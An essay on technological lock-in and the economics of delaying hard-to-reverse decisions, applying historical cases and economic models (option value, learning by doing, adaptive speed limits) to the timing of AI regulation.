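The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In the 1980s the economic historian Paul David argued that its designers chose the layout partly to stop the keys from jamming on an early typewriter that soon went out of use. But typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. David thought this kept out the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which some experiments had found to be much faster.

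*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert, who has sided with David in the wider dispute, it showed that David had relied on dubious experiments, and it cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, puts it at about 10%. Liebowitz and Margolis did not answer David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY win. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but offered no evidence that any did at the time. History probably explains why people type on QWERTY, but they lose little by it, and retraining them would cost more than it saved.

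An outcome is path dependent if it depends on earlier events and not only on present conditions. In a later article, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished cases of path dependence by how much harm they do. Suppose every hospital in a country uses the same AI tool to write up patients' notes. If the rival tools are no better, the early choice did no harm. If a rival would have saved more time, but switching to it now would cost more than it saved, the early choice is regrettable but the hospitals are right to stay. There is a remediable error only if switching would repay its full cost and the hospitals still don't switch. Liebowitz and Margolis count only remediable errors as market failures, and argue that nobody has demonstrated one.

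Puffert replies that people usually make these choices with poor foresight, so they can end up with a costly outcome that no one can fix. A late regulator should let the hospitals keep their current tool if switching would cost more than it saves. An earlier regulator might have avoided the loss, but only if someone could have known which tool would turn out better.

### Sunk investment and the light-water reactor

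Money already spent can keep an inferior system in use. Suppose an insurer has paid $4 million to install an AI claims tool and pays $1 million a year to run it. A more accurate tool would also cost $4 million to install, but only $800,000 a year to run. The insurer would choose the second tool if it were starting afresh, but it keeps the first because the savings would take 20 years to cover the cost of switching. This kind of entrenchment weakens as the equipment wears out, which is why Puffert considers it the least interesting kind.

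Investment in learning lasts longer because engineers use their experience of one generation of a technology to build the next. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this happened with light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The US Navy adopted them early for submarines and spent heavily on developing them. When a market for civilian power stations emerged, light water had a large head start, and by the time other designs were ready, it was entrenched. Yet in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed poised to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

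Cowan treats light water reactors as inferior to other designs, but this is hard to test because no other design received as much development. The case is also awkward for people who want governments to act early, since government money gave light water its head start. If the armed forces bought most of their AI from one company, they could give its approach a similar advantage long before anyone knew whether it was the safest.

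### Complementary systems

When a railway replaces worn-out track, it keeps the same width, or gauge, so that its existing trains can still run. It then buys new trains to fit the track. A gauge once used for horse-drawn coal carts long outlasted the carts in this way. According to Puffert, many railway engineers would now choose a wider gauge but do not think the gain would justify the cost of converting. Spain's gauge differs from that of France, and converting it was estimated to cost $5 billion.

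AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or comparing prices, also have to work with other software. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes agents as consolidating around the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs and data. Anthropic released the protocol in late 2024, and the major providers adopted it within a year. Anthropic has since given it to a foundation whose governing board consists of platform providers and in which organisations representing users have no formal standing. If thousands of shops and banks build their services around the protocol, a regulator who wants agents to work differently may have to change all of those services too.

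Gamba and colleagues compare the protocol with the interface that Google's Chrome browser offers to ad blockers. Ad blockers could once inspect and cancel each request as the browser made it. Google announced a redesign in 2019 that requires them to give Chrome a limited set of rules in advance. Google defended the change as good for security and speed, and developers disagree about how much blocking it prevents. But users who want the old kind of blocker now have to switch to another browser, such as Firefox.

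The comparison shows how a technical choice can settle a question that the public might have wanted to debate. It is weaker evidence about whether the choice will last. Gamba and colleagues think that the decisions about AI agents are not yet hard to change. A common protocol may also make it easier to replace one company's model with another's, because both can connect to the same programs. The standard would then become more entrenched, while the companies that use it would become less so.

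### Lost human skills

People who hand a task to AI may become worse at doing it themselves. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting these growths, which they then used for some examinations but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

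The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. In examinations with the AI tool, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier, which suggests that lost skill is not the whole explanation. The study also cannot distinguish doctors who had lost an ability from doctors who paid less attention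 because they had got used to the AI's help, and it did not follow them long enough to show whether they recovered.

If the effect is real, it would make the tool harder to withdraw. A regulator who withdrew it after finding a fault could not immediately restore the earlier standard of care, because doctors would for a time miss more growths than they did before they used it. Hospitals could reduce this loss of skill by having doctors do some examinations without AI, just as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

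Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, explains why people might stop checking AI's work even when they can see the danger. Suppose two law firms use AI to draft contracts. If both check the drafts carefully, each earns 6. If neither does, each earns 3, because clients come to trust contracts less. If only one checks, it earns 1, while its rival works faster and earns 8. Each firm earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so neither checks and both earn 3 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

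Hila then adapts Arthur's formula so that the value of delegating work to AI is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a benefit that grows with the number of other users. If quality is 10 and effort is 2, an early user gets a value of 5. When 100 people delegate, unnoticed errors reduce quality to 8, so quality divided by effort falls to 4. But each user also gains 2 from working the same way as everyone else, which brings the total to 6. Each person now has more reason to delegate than the early user had, even though the work is worse.

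This is a theory without data, and it assumes that widespread use damages people's judgement. Hila expects some users to keep checking and thinks lock-in could break down if too many errors built up. Clients could speed this up by paying more for contracts that a lawyer has demonstrably checked. The dilemma is worst where buyers cannot tell careful from careless work, and disclosure or audit rules could help there.

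### Organised beneficiaries and legal commitments

Companies that profit from a technology have the money and the motive to protect it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. The paper also cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Such lobbying can meet resistance. After somebody leaked Anthropic's draft, AI safety groups objected, and the company promised to rewrite parts of it.

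Laws can protect those who benefit from an existing technology more strongly than lobbying alone. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons, many of them owned by the collieries. According to Puffert, the historian Scott calculated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have reduced operating costs by about 56%. But regulations meant to protect wagon owners from the railways required the railways either to carry the old wagons at fixed rates or to pay their owners substantial compensation. A few new wagons would also have saved little while most of the old ones remained in use. The railways modernised only after the government nationalised them and the collieries following the Second World War.

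Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons because they suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few customers who benefited. If Scott is right, the wagons come close to being the kind of remediable error that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted anyone had found. Liebowitz and Margolis would still ask whether changing the law earlier would have cost more than it saved, which Scott did not calculate.

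A government could create the same problem with AI. Suppose Congress licensed advanced models and, to reassure investors, promised to compensate developers if a regulator later withdrew a licence. Officials who found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model would then have to weigh the danger against paying billions of dollars in compensation. Legislators can avoid this by making licences temporary or by stating in advance that developers will receive no compensation if they lose a licence because of a safety failure.

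### Releases that nobody can recall

Most entrenchment makes a technology harder to change, but nobody can recall published model weights. If a company discovers, a month after publishing a model's weights, that the model can help people break into water companies' computers, users can still keep their copies and retrain them to remove the safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

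Once an AI model is published, a single copy held by someone who would misuse it may be enough to make a recall pointless, even if the model has few users. In Arthur's model, by contrast, control weakens as the number of users grows. A government that wants to prevent such misuse therefore has to act before publication.

Regulators would still have some influence afterwards. They could order large cloud companies not to run the model and forbid hospitals or banks to use it, which would reach most ordinary users but not a determined attacker. The model would also fall behind newer ones, so if its main fault is bad medical advice, people will move to something better. That helps less if the model has a dangerous ability, which remains useful to an attacker until the water companies repair their computers.

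Publishing a model's weights makes users less dependent on its developer, but it can also put the model out of a regulator's reach. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business.

### When customers cannot leave

Customers who can easily switch vendors may force an AI company to fix its product without a regulator. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models the case where switching is hard. A vendor decides how much to spend on safety and how open to make its AI to inspection, and the customer then decides how closely to monitor it. Evidence of harm is useful to the customer only if the customer can credibly threaten to leave or demand compensation, and high switching costs weaken both threats. The customer therefore monitors less, and the vendor, facing less risk of a penalty, spends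 less on safety.

The vendor still supplies exactly as much documentation as buyers require. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance: the vendor meets a visible standard but does less about the harm than would be best for society. In their worked example, the AI has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing.

| | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's safety effort | Chance of harm |
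|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching costs, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching costs and independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Making it easier to switch reduces the chance of harm by about a quarter. Audits eliminate the rest, and would do so even if switching remained difficult. With these numbers, audits less than half as strong as those in the table would be enough, however hard it is to switch.

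This result is mildly encouraging for a government that has waited. In the model, lock-in weakens customers but not the regulator, who can still succeed by introducing audits late. However, the model treats the regulator's powers as given, so it leaves out that an entrenched vendor might use its profits to lobby against audits. Burnat and Davidson also warn that auditors who depend on the companies they inspect would achieve little. They chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and real audits are very unlikely to reduce harm to zero.

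### Regulatory debt

AI may be hard to regulate partly because governments left the industries around it alone. Ramzanali and Lenhart call this "regulatory debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that help finish a product on time but make every later change take longer. A government builds up regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other purposes instead of passing laws that suit a new technology and the companies selling it.

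Developers train AI models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, run them in the cloud, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States never properly regulated these markets, so a few large companies came to dominate them and can now use that dominance in AI. A law that covers only frontier models leaves these markets as they are. For example, if no law required data brokers to record where their data came from, a regulator may be unable to find out whether a company trained its model on people's medical searches.

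Ramzanali and Lenhart trace part of the debt to 1973, when a government advisory committee recommended that people be able to see and correct records about themselves, and that data be used only for the purpose for which it was collected. Congress put these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but applied them only to federal agencies. It later passed narrow laws in response to scandals or for particular industries. For example, it passed a law protecting video rental records after a reporter obtained the rental history of a Supreme Court nominee. They want Congress to create one expert agency with powers over AI safety, competition and data protection.

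Ramzanali and Lenhart argue persuasively that missing laws on data and competition make some AI problems harder to solve. But the European Union has a general privacy law and rules that force large platforms to open up to competitors, and it still had to postpone its main duties for high-risk AI systems. Passing such laws may therefore help without making AI easy to regulate. Ramzanali and Lenhart also say that the recent state laws on frontier AI add to the debt of missing laws because they are only partial. This seems too harsh, since laws that require companies to report serious incidents give legislators some of the information they need to write a more complete law.

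Regulatory debt also differs from the other mechanisms because much of it built up before today's chatbots existed. A government that had regulated AI from the start would still have inherited it, and a new agency for AI alone would not remove it.

### A model, a supplier or AI as a whole

The main reason to doubt that AI is becoming entrenched is that companies replace their models so quickly. David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, complained that new generations of models arrive within weeks of each other. This pace is bad for courts, but it makes the technology easier to change. A new rule on car exhausts takes many years to affect most cars on the road, because people keep their old ones. But a new rule on testing AI models could apply to most of the models people use within months, because companies will have replaced the old ones by then.

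In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks. This is good evidence that a government can still control a model that runs on a company's own servers. But it is a poor test of entrenchment, because the models were so new that few customers could have come to depend on them.

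How hard AI is to change depends on what a regulator wants to change. Suppose a bank uses AI to answer its customers' questions. To move to a newer model from the same supplier, the bank has to repeat its tests and adjust some of the instructions it gives the model, which might take a few weeks. To change supplier, it may also have to train the new model on the bank's records and rebuild the software that connects the model to customers' accounts. To give up AI, it would have to hire and train hundreds of people to do work that its remaining staff no longer know how to do, while its competitors kept their costs lower.

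Network effects and sunk investment can tie a bank to a supplier, but rival suppliers have a strong reason to help it switch, while no company has a similar reason to help it give up AI. Lost skills and changes in how people work also persist when the bank changes models. Entrenchment is therefore weakest for a single model, stronger for a supplier and probably strongest for reliance on AI as a whole, although the evidence on lost skills is still thin. The exception is a model with published weights, which can remain impossible to recall long after most people have stopped using it.

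Reliance on AI could still decline. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that predictions of people gradually losing control to AI leave out organised opposition. He expects public reaction to change the course of AI's adoption, possibly in sudden jumps, and countries to move at different speeds. This is a useful correction to any theory in which adoption only increases. But he includes lock-in among the social mechanisms at work, and the existence of opposition does not show how often it will succeed.

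A government can therefore wait longer with some rules than with others. If it wants companies to test their models differently, it can change the rule for the next model with almost no disruption to the bank's business. A ban on using AI to answer the bank's customers, however, becomes more expensive with every year of delay. The rapid replacement of models also offers little protection against a flaw that they all share, because the bank would have no safe model to switch to.

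## The economics of waiting when choices are hard to reverse

The need to wait for more information can be an argument for or against early regulation of AI. If a government delays a rule, companies can release their products in the meantime, but delaying those releases usually requires a rule. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when it is better to postpone a choice that is hard to reverse, and their models can help governments judge which kind of delay is wiser.

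### Option value

Suppose a government is deciding whether to clear an old forest for a mine. If it waits, it can still clear the forest next year, but if it clears the forest now, it cannot put it back. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people who are unsure how much they will value a natural area later should be slower to convert it. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

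The forest has option value because leaving it standing keeps the choice open, and this is true even if the government does not dislike risk. If the government learns next year that the forest shelters a valuable species, it can keep the forest, and if it learns that there isn't one, it can dig the mine. Once the forest is gone, the government can't act on what it learns. But waiting has option value only if the government will learn something that could change its decision. If it will know no more next year than it does now, it should compare the mine with the forest and choose.

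### A two-period example

Suppose an AI system that helps hospitals choose treatments is worth $10 billion a year if it is safe and loses $30 billion a year if it is harmful. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and the government is planning over a two-year period.

If every hospital adopts the system at once, the average result in the first year is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. By the end of that year, everyone knows whether the system is safe. If it is, it earns another 10. If it is not, the government will either pay a reversal cost, k, to remove it or accept another loss of 30, whichever is cheaper. Full deployment is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 × min(k, 30), where min(k, 30) is the smaller of k and 30.

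A one-year ban gives up the first year's benefit of 2. If researchers learn during that year whether the system is safe, the government approves it only if it is, so the ban is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The ban also avoids any cost of reversal, so it beats full deployment when k is more than 10.

However, if only real use can reveal the truth, the government learns nothing during the ban. It then approves the system in the second year without knowing the truth, and the ban is worth only 2. Full deployment is worth at least 4, so it is better than the ban no matter how hard the system is to remove.

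The government could also start with a tenth of the hospitals. If this pilot reveals the truth, it earns 0.2 in the first year and 8 in the second, and the government would have only a tenth as much to reverse. The pilot is worth 8.2 − 0.02 × min(k, 30), which also beats full deployment when k is more than 10.

| Cost of reversal (k) | Full deployment | Ban, if waiting reveals the truth | Ban, if only use reveals it | Pilot that reveals the truth |
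|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 30 or more | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7.6 |

When deployment is easy to reverse, full deployment is best even with a one in five chance of serious harm. When it is hard to reverse, the ban is best if waiting is enough to learn whether the technology would cause that harm, and the pilot is best if people can learn this only by using it.

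The bottom row also shows how large option value can be. A planner who forgot that more information was coming would value the ban at 2 and full deployment at 4, and would deploy. Accounting for that information raises the value of the ban to 8, so the ban's option value is 6.

The pilot looks good partly because, in this example, it never misses a harmful system. Suppose instead that it can miss one, that every hospital then adopts the harmful system in the second year, and that k is 20. The pilot then beats full deployment only if it has at least a 68% chance of exposing the harm. For the same reason, the ban needs about a 67% chance that researchers will discover the harm while it is in force. A government that delays a product without paying anyone to study it probably won't meet that condition.

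### Sunk costs on both sides

A ban or a safety rule can also be hard to reverse. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a government that faces irreversible environmental damage but whose policy also has sunk costs, which nobody can recover. If a power company installs equipment to clean its smoke and the smoke turns out to be harmless, the company has wasted the money. That risk is a reason to delay the rule, but if the smoke is harmful, the damage builds up while the government waits, which is a reason to act sooner.

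The same trade-off arises when a government decides whether to make an AI company build a $5 million monitoring system. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, without monitoring, the company's model will cause $30 million of damage this year, and that by next year everyone will know whether the model is dangerous. Building the system now costs $5 million. Waiting costs nothing if the model is safe, but $35 million if it is dangerous, because the damage is done and the system must still be built. That averages $7 million, so the government should require monitoring now. If the system cost $9 million, waiting would cost $7.8 million on average, and the government should wait. Waiting has the lower average cost whenever the system costs more than $7.5 million.

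Supporters of laissez-faire can therefore claim option value too, since a government that has not yet written a rule keeps its choices open. Their argument is strongest when a rule requires unrecoverable spending, such as building a new licensing agency, and weaker for a duty to report accidents, which has few sunk costs.

Governments can also be slow to lift rules they no longer need. The two-period example assumes that the government ends the ban as soon as it knows the system is safe. On that assumption, if k is 20, the ban is worth 8 and full deployment is worth 6. But full deployment is better if there is more than a one in four chance that the government would keep the ban even after learning that the system is safe. Rogers's findings on medical devices suggest that this is a realistic worry.

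### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which a journal published the following year, extend this reasoning to a technology that many industries could adopt at different times. They make four main assumptions:

- The new technology makes output grow faster each year, instead of giving a single boost.
- It may have a hidden danger, such as its use in large cyberattacks, which would come to light on an unpredictable date. They call this event a disaster.
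- After a disaster, each industry that uses the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those industries cannot switch back.
- People learn about the danger only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology.

An industry should adopt the technology when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it after a disaster. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster this year, the chance that the industry could not switch back, and the lasting damage if it couldn't. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first. Adoption should be slow at first and then accelerate as people grow more confident in the technology.

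Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the danger has a 20% chance of existing. If it exists, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it and suffer damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the danger exists falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, but almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

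Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, odd as that seems. Suppose an industry cannot stop using a technology that does $1 more damage than good this year, and that this loss grows as the technology improves. At the 4% annual discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use, all the future losses together are worth $71 today if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, but $500 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them.

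This result is correct within the model but depends heavily on the discount rate. At a rate of 5% instead of 4%, the two losses are worth $42 and $83, so faster growth doubles the loss instead of multiplying it by seven. The result also holds only if the damage after a disaster is at least as large as the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented people from misusing the technology.

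The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for AI. With the same numbers, the model's formula implies that no industry should adopt the slower-growing technology for about 18 years, or the faster-growing one for about nine. Adoption of the faster-growing technology falls behind only after about 22 years. Much of the early delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it were already more than 25% more productive, the safest industries should adopt it immediately. Many companies could reasonably claim that advantage for AI in some of their work, so the model supports delaying the riskiest uses more strongly than delaying AI as a whole.

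Without regulation, companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each industry could correct both mistakes, but the government would need to know a great deal about each industry. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that keeping the most dangerous industries from using the technology until the risk has fallen could be a workable alternative.

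Even without regulation, companies sometimes have their own reasons to delay adopting AI. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait for better systems. If a system installed today would capture only a small part of future improvements, faster progress can make the firm put off full adoption. Tewari is an investor, and the paper is theoretical, with no evidence about how companies behave. But a firm that waits for a better system is protecting its own budget, so it may still adopt too early from the point of view of anyone its system might hurt.

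### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman rely only on learning by waiting, in which people discover a technology's effects as time passes. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the case for delay changes, and sometimes reverses, under learning by doing, in which people must use the technology at scale to discover its effects.

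Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning". It works well when a product behaves in the laboratory much as it will in the world, as many drugs do, but badly when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, an experiment might show that students who use a chatbot put less effort into their essays, but not how schools would change their teaching once every student had one.

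In Gans's model, the chance of noticing that a technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Any harm is certain to be noticed if everyone adopts the technology, but the chance is only one in ten if a tenth of the economy does. Under this assumption, the pilot with a tenth of the hospitals would usually miss a harmful system, so it would be worth less than 3, compared with at least 4 for full deployment.

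Learning by doing makes a government more willing to deploy a technology that it can withdraw freely. With the payoffs in the hospital example, a government that learned nothing from using the system would deploy it only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If a year's use reveals whether the system is harmful and removal is free, deployment is worthwhile up to a 40% chance. Between 25% and 40%, the government accepts an expected loss in the first year to learn whether to keep the system for the second.

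If nobody can withdraw the technology, optimists should deploy it more slowly, though pessimists should sometimes deploy it sooner. In the hospital example, if the chance of harm is 20%, the best start is to deploy the system in two-thirds of hospitals, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for full deployment. If the chance is 28%, a government that expected to learn nothing would reject the system. But starting in about 43% of hospitals is worth 0.3, because the government could extend the system to the rest if the news was good.

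Gans's argument is a serious objection to a pause that produces no information. In his model, however, the government can survive a bad first period and do better in the second. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that makes students lazy, but not for an AI model that helps someone cause an epidemic, because the first clear evidence from its use could be the epidemic itself. Gans says his paper is mainly about familiar harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power, which he doubts governments could learn to control by experimenting.

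Learning by doing also makes it risky to switch to an alternative technology. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing versions of a technology, either of which might be harmful. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being harmful, and every company uses version A for a while without trouble. The chance that A is harmful falls to zero, while the chance for B remains 20%. If half of the companies had used each version without trouble, both chances would have fallen to about 11%. A government that wants an alternative ready in case A fails therefore has to let some companies use B, which leaves it less sure about A. Gans concludes that it can be better to put more research into the leading version, so that its benefits outweigh any harm that appears. This works only when the possible harm is limited, and the model assumes that the harm is at most twice the gain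 from a single improvement.

### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also assumes that people learn from use. It further assumes that the developer believes a model is safer than the regulator thinks it is, and that the regulator cannot observe the developer's belief.

This disagreement weakens the usual economic remedy of making companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the hospital system brings 10 in benefits, all of which go to its developer, and would cause 40 of damage if harmful. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 30% and expects damage of 12, so it would prefer not to release the system. The developer puts the chance at 2% and expects to pay only 0.8, so it releases the system even though it would have to pay for all the harm. Shavell's case for regulation relied partly on companies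 being unable to pay, but this developer could pay in full and releases the system because it thinks harm is unlikely.

A tax in advance does not solve the problem either. To work, it would have to be higher for overly optimistic developers. A developer who knew this would pretend to be worried in order to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the model immediately or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the model, so it never has to find out what the developer believes. They point out that companies already run limited releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

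How well this works depends on how much a small test reveals. In their model, the chance that a test produces useful information is (users in the test ÷ users needed for certainty)^α, where α is below 1. If a test of one million people is certain to reveal the risks and α is 0.5, a test of 10,000 people has a 10% chance of doing so. If α is 0.1, the chance is 63%. Nobody has estimated α for AI, and it probably varies by type of harm. A test of 10,000 people would quickly show whether a chatbot gives wrong doses, but could easily miss a flaw that appears only when thousands of companies' systems interact.

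Guerreiro and colleagues also measure social welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, two-stage approval needlessly delays a safe product. The researchers assume that regulators can undo a release, and they treat an irreversible release as if everyone ignored the second period. This removes the benefit of learning, but it also removes the continuing harm from a system that nobody can withdraw. Their proposal therefore suits a hosted chatbot much better than a model with published weights.

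### Adaptive speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, by training larger models or deploying them more widely. It learns as the scale increases and as time passes, but it can never reduce the scale. The government knows no more than the company and does not know how the company learns. The company cares less than society about losses, or gains more from success, so it tends to take too much risk.

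Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date. The government sets the cap by working out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it ran the company itself, using only what it knows at the time. The company pays no tax below the cap but cannot go above it. Good news allows the cap to rise faster, and bad news can hold it where it is. The cap never falls, because the company could not undo the scale it had already reached.

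In the hospital example, such a cap can range from no restriction to a permanent ban. If the system is impossible to remove and the government will learn within a year whether it is safe, the cap is zero in the first year and rises to full deployment in the second if the system is safe, which amounts to a one-year ban. If nobody can ever learn whether it is safe, the cap depends on the chance of harm. At 20%, the government would deploy at once, so the cap restricts nothing, while at 30% the cap stays at zero permanently.

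Their first theorem is about the worst case for society, across everything the company might learn and every preference that fits their assumptions. In that case, no tax, subsidy or other limit guarantees a better result than a firm upper limit on how fast the company scales up. A company more eager than society to scale up will slow down only for a good reason, so the government can safely let it slow down. But the company's optimism is a poor guide to how fast it should go, so the government needs to set the upper limit.

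*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a tax is less safe. A company that pays a steady tax on development might learn just enough at each step to carry on when a government with the same information would stop. If the danger is rare and extreme, every month without a disaster makes the company a little more confident. In the worst case, the loss to society has no limit.

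The second theorem concerns whether the government will keep its word. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and would never later make the government want to replace it with a clearly better one. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may rush ahead or hold back to influence the next rule. The speed limit is therefore more credible than a promise to impose a strict rule years from now, when the government may no longer want to.

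The theorems do not show that a speed limit gives the best result on average, since protecting against the worst case may sacrifice benefits in more likely ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that the theorems also don't establish how high the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. The theorems assume, too, that the company loses at least something whenever society does. This excludes Acemoglu and Lensman's platform that profits from disinformation, which might keep growing after it learned that its product was harmful. A cap would still limit the damage, but there would be no reason to trust the company's choices below it.

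Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that AI already needs a speed limit. They say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments appears premature, since people have learned a great deal from more powerful models without significant harm. That judgment, written in June 2026, is harder to defend after a year in which companies repeatedly disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks. They also say that slower growth could buy time for safety research and new laws. If such measures become harder as a technology spreads, the case for a low early cap is stronger than it would be if learning were the only consideration.

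### Informed regulators, foreign rivals and known odds

All of these models assume that the government knows a great deal. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner knows how damaging a disaster would be in each industry and how fast the danger would come to light, although they admit that such numbers are hugely uncertain. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume less, since their government need not know what the company has learned. But the outcome they guarantee is only as good as the decisions the government could make using its own knowledge. A government that cannot tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one will set a cap that is too high or too low. The government also has to observe how far the technology has spread, which is easier for an AI model on a company's own servers than for copies of a published one.

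The models also leave out foreign rivals. Suppose k is 20, so that the ban in the hospital example is worth 8 and full deployment 6. If a year's delay also helps a foreign competitor enough to reduce the ban's value by 3, the ban is worth 5 and full deployment is better. But if the system is impossible to remove, full deployment is worth only 4 and the ban is still better. A rival reduces the value of waiting, but waiting can still be the better choice. Anyone who cites competition with China as a reason not to wait should therefore estimate how much a particular delay would set the country back.

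Foreign rivals can also make waiting more attractive. If the truth emerges only through use and another country adopts the hospital system first, a government can watch what happens there. Its own ban is then worth 8 instead of 2. But if both countries wait for each other, neither learns anything and each gets only 2. Gans notes that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning. The argument for waiting while others go first works for treatments and teaching, but not for a danger that crosses borders, such as a model that foreign hackers could use against any country's hospitals.

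The assumption of known odds matters most. If k is 20 and waiting reveals the truth, the ban is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 17%. A regulator who puts the chance at 15% should therefore approve the system and one who puts it at 20% should ban it, although no evidence available in advance could show which estimate is right. If a harmful system lost 300 a year instead of 30 and nobody could remove it, the threshold would fall to about 1.6%. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) cite a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI in which the estimates of a fairly cautious respondent and a fairly relaxed one differed by a factor of about 100. People who disagree that much could accept the same model and still recommend opposite policies.

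### What governments could measure

Governments can measure several of the quantities in these models more easily than the chance of a disaster.

| Quantity | Possible evidence | Favours early limits if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reversal | Length of contracts, time needed to remove a system, whether anyone has published the weights | High |
| Learning before release | Share of serious flaws that tests find before users do | High |
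| Time before harm shows | Gap between release and the first reliable reports | Long |
| Benefit of earlier use | Results from similar hospitals with and without the system | Low |
| Sunk cost of the rule | Compliance spending that companies could not recover | Low |

The most useful pair of factors is how hard the decision is to reverse and how much can be learned before release, because together they settle most of the hospital example. If reversal is easy, a government can usually let people use the technology and watch for problems. If reversal is hard and tests work, it should wait for the tests. If reversal is hard and the government can learn only from use, it should start small, provided that a small trial can reveal the harm.

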